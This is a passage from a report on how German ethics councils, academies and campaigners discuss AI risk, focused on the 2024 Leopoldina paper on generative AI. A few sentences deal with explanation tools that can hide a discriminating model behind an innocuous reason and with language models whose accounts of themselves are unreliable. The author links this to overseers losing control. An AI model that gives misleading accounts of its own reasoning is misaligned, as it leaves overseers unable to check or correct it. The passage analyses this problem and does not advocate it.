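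The reference list for the interview, *Artificial intelligence out of control?*, includes the Center for AI Safety's statement and *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a 2023 paper led by Bengio. Frank Hutter, a professor of machine learning in Freiburg, is one of the paper's many international co-authors, so concern about extreme risks in Germany extended beyond novelists and campaigners to at least one researcher in the field.

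The campaigners ask for more than was asked for in 2015. PauseAI's *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern* calls for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. This is narrower than a ban on all risky research and broader than a six-month pause. It still faces the old objection that the work would move to whichever country stayed outside the agreement, which is presumably why PauseAI wants an international one.

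Hügel, writing for a civil rights organisation, reports the fear that an AI that improves itself ever faster could one day displace human beings, and the warning that people may pass tipping points without noticing. The Council had also used the image of tipping points, but only for changes in people.

### The 2024 paper on generative AI

In November 2024 Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg, who had all contributed to the opinion, published the discussion paper *Generative AI* with the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. The three wrote in their own names, not the academy's. Spiecker had helped with the opinion's legal passages, and von Luxburg had testified at the public hearing.

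Unlike the opinion, the paper is entirely about language models and image generators, and it is more dismissive of catastrophic risk. The Council had written that superintelligence would play no role in its discussion, while Simon and colleagues warn readers against "pseudo debates" about the singularity and the end of humanity. They list these with the dissolution of the labour market, legal personality for machines, and chatbots that seem to be conscious.

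They do give a reason, writing that AI systems currently have no understanding or consciousness, but recognise patterns in enormous amounts of data and recombine them. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a chatbot is suffering, but not to fears about jobs or human survival, which concern what machines do. It is weaker still because it covers only current systems, and the signatories of the May statement were talking about later ones.

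The paper's own findings make the dismissal harder to defend. It explains why nobody should rely on programs that are supposed to explain an AI's decisions. If a bank's model rejects a loan, for example, a second program might explain that the applicant is too old and earns too little. But different methods of producing such explanations often lead to completely different results, even though each method is technically plausible. A bank could even pair a discriminating model with a program that always gives an innocuous reason, and outside experts could not detect this however thoroughly they checked. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't help, because its answer sounds logical but is unreliable.

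Simon and colleagues conclude that where people must be able to check the reasons for a decision, as in court, they should use simpler models such as decision trees, even if these perform less well. They also say that a complex network has no single real reason for its decision, which goes too far given what researchers have since found inside such networks. But if they are right about explanations, anyone who must control a very capable model faces the same difficulty as a judge, with more at stake. An overseer who cannot find out why a model did something, and cannot trust what it reports, has good grounds to worry about loss of control, whether or not the model is conscious.

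The paper names seven problem areas: removing bias, explanations, deception, power, AI as critical infrastructure, diffuse responsibility together with gaps in control, and openness. The list does not include catastrophic risk as such. Treating AI itself as infrastructure is an advance on the opinion, which dealt mostly with AI as a tool for running electricity grids and other networks.

### Has anyone changed their mind?

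If Simon's view has changed, it has hardened. In 2023 she still saw the point of a pause, but a year later she and her co-authors wanted the end of humanity off the agenda. Buyx has become more specific about misuse and is just as sure that machines will remain machines. There is too little material from different years to tell whether the views of Grunwald, Dabrock and Nida-Rümelin have changed.

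The Council has mostly turned to other subjects since its membership changed in 2024. Presseportal's *16 News von Deutscher Ethikrat* (2026) first lists releases on social media, the protection of democracy, and what pupils think a good life is. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Schutz, Teilhabe und Befähigung von Kindern und Jugendlichen in der digitalen Welt* (2026), an opinion of 11 June on children in the digital world, comes closest to AI. Like the 2023 opinion, it avoids general answers. It opposes a blanket ban on social media and recommends protection graded by risk, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's press release, *Kein pauschales Social-Media-Verbot für Kinder und Jugendliche*.

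The German Ethics Council may be interested in frontier AI even though these headlines don't mention it. According to its website, the Council held plenary sessions in mid-November and early December 2026, and members may well discuss topics there that never become an opinion.

Simon, the member who knew the 2023 opinion best, left the Council in June 2026 when her term ended. Politikexpress' *Catrin Misselhorn in den Deutschen Ethikrat berufen* (2026) names her successor. Misselhorn, a philosopher in Göttingen whom the federal government nominated, took up the seat on 1 December. She has written a book on machine ethics, the study of whether developers can and should enable machines to make moral decisions. The Council's majority in 2023 thought that no machine could ever really make such decisions.
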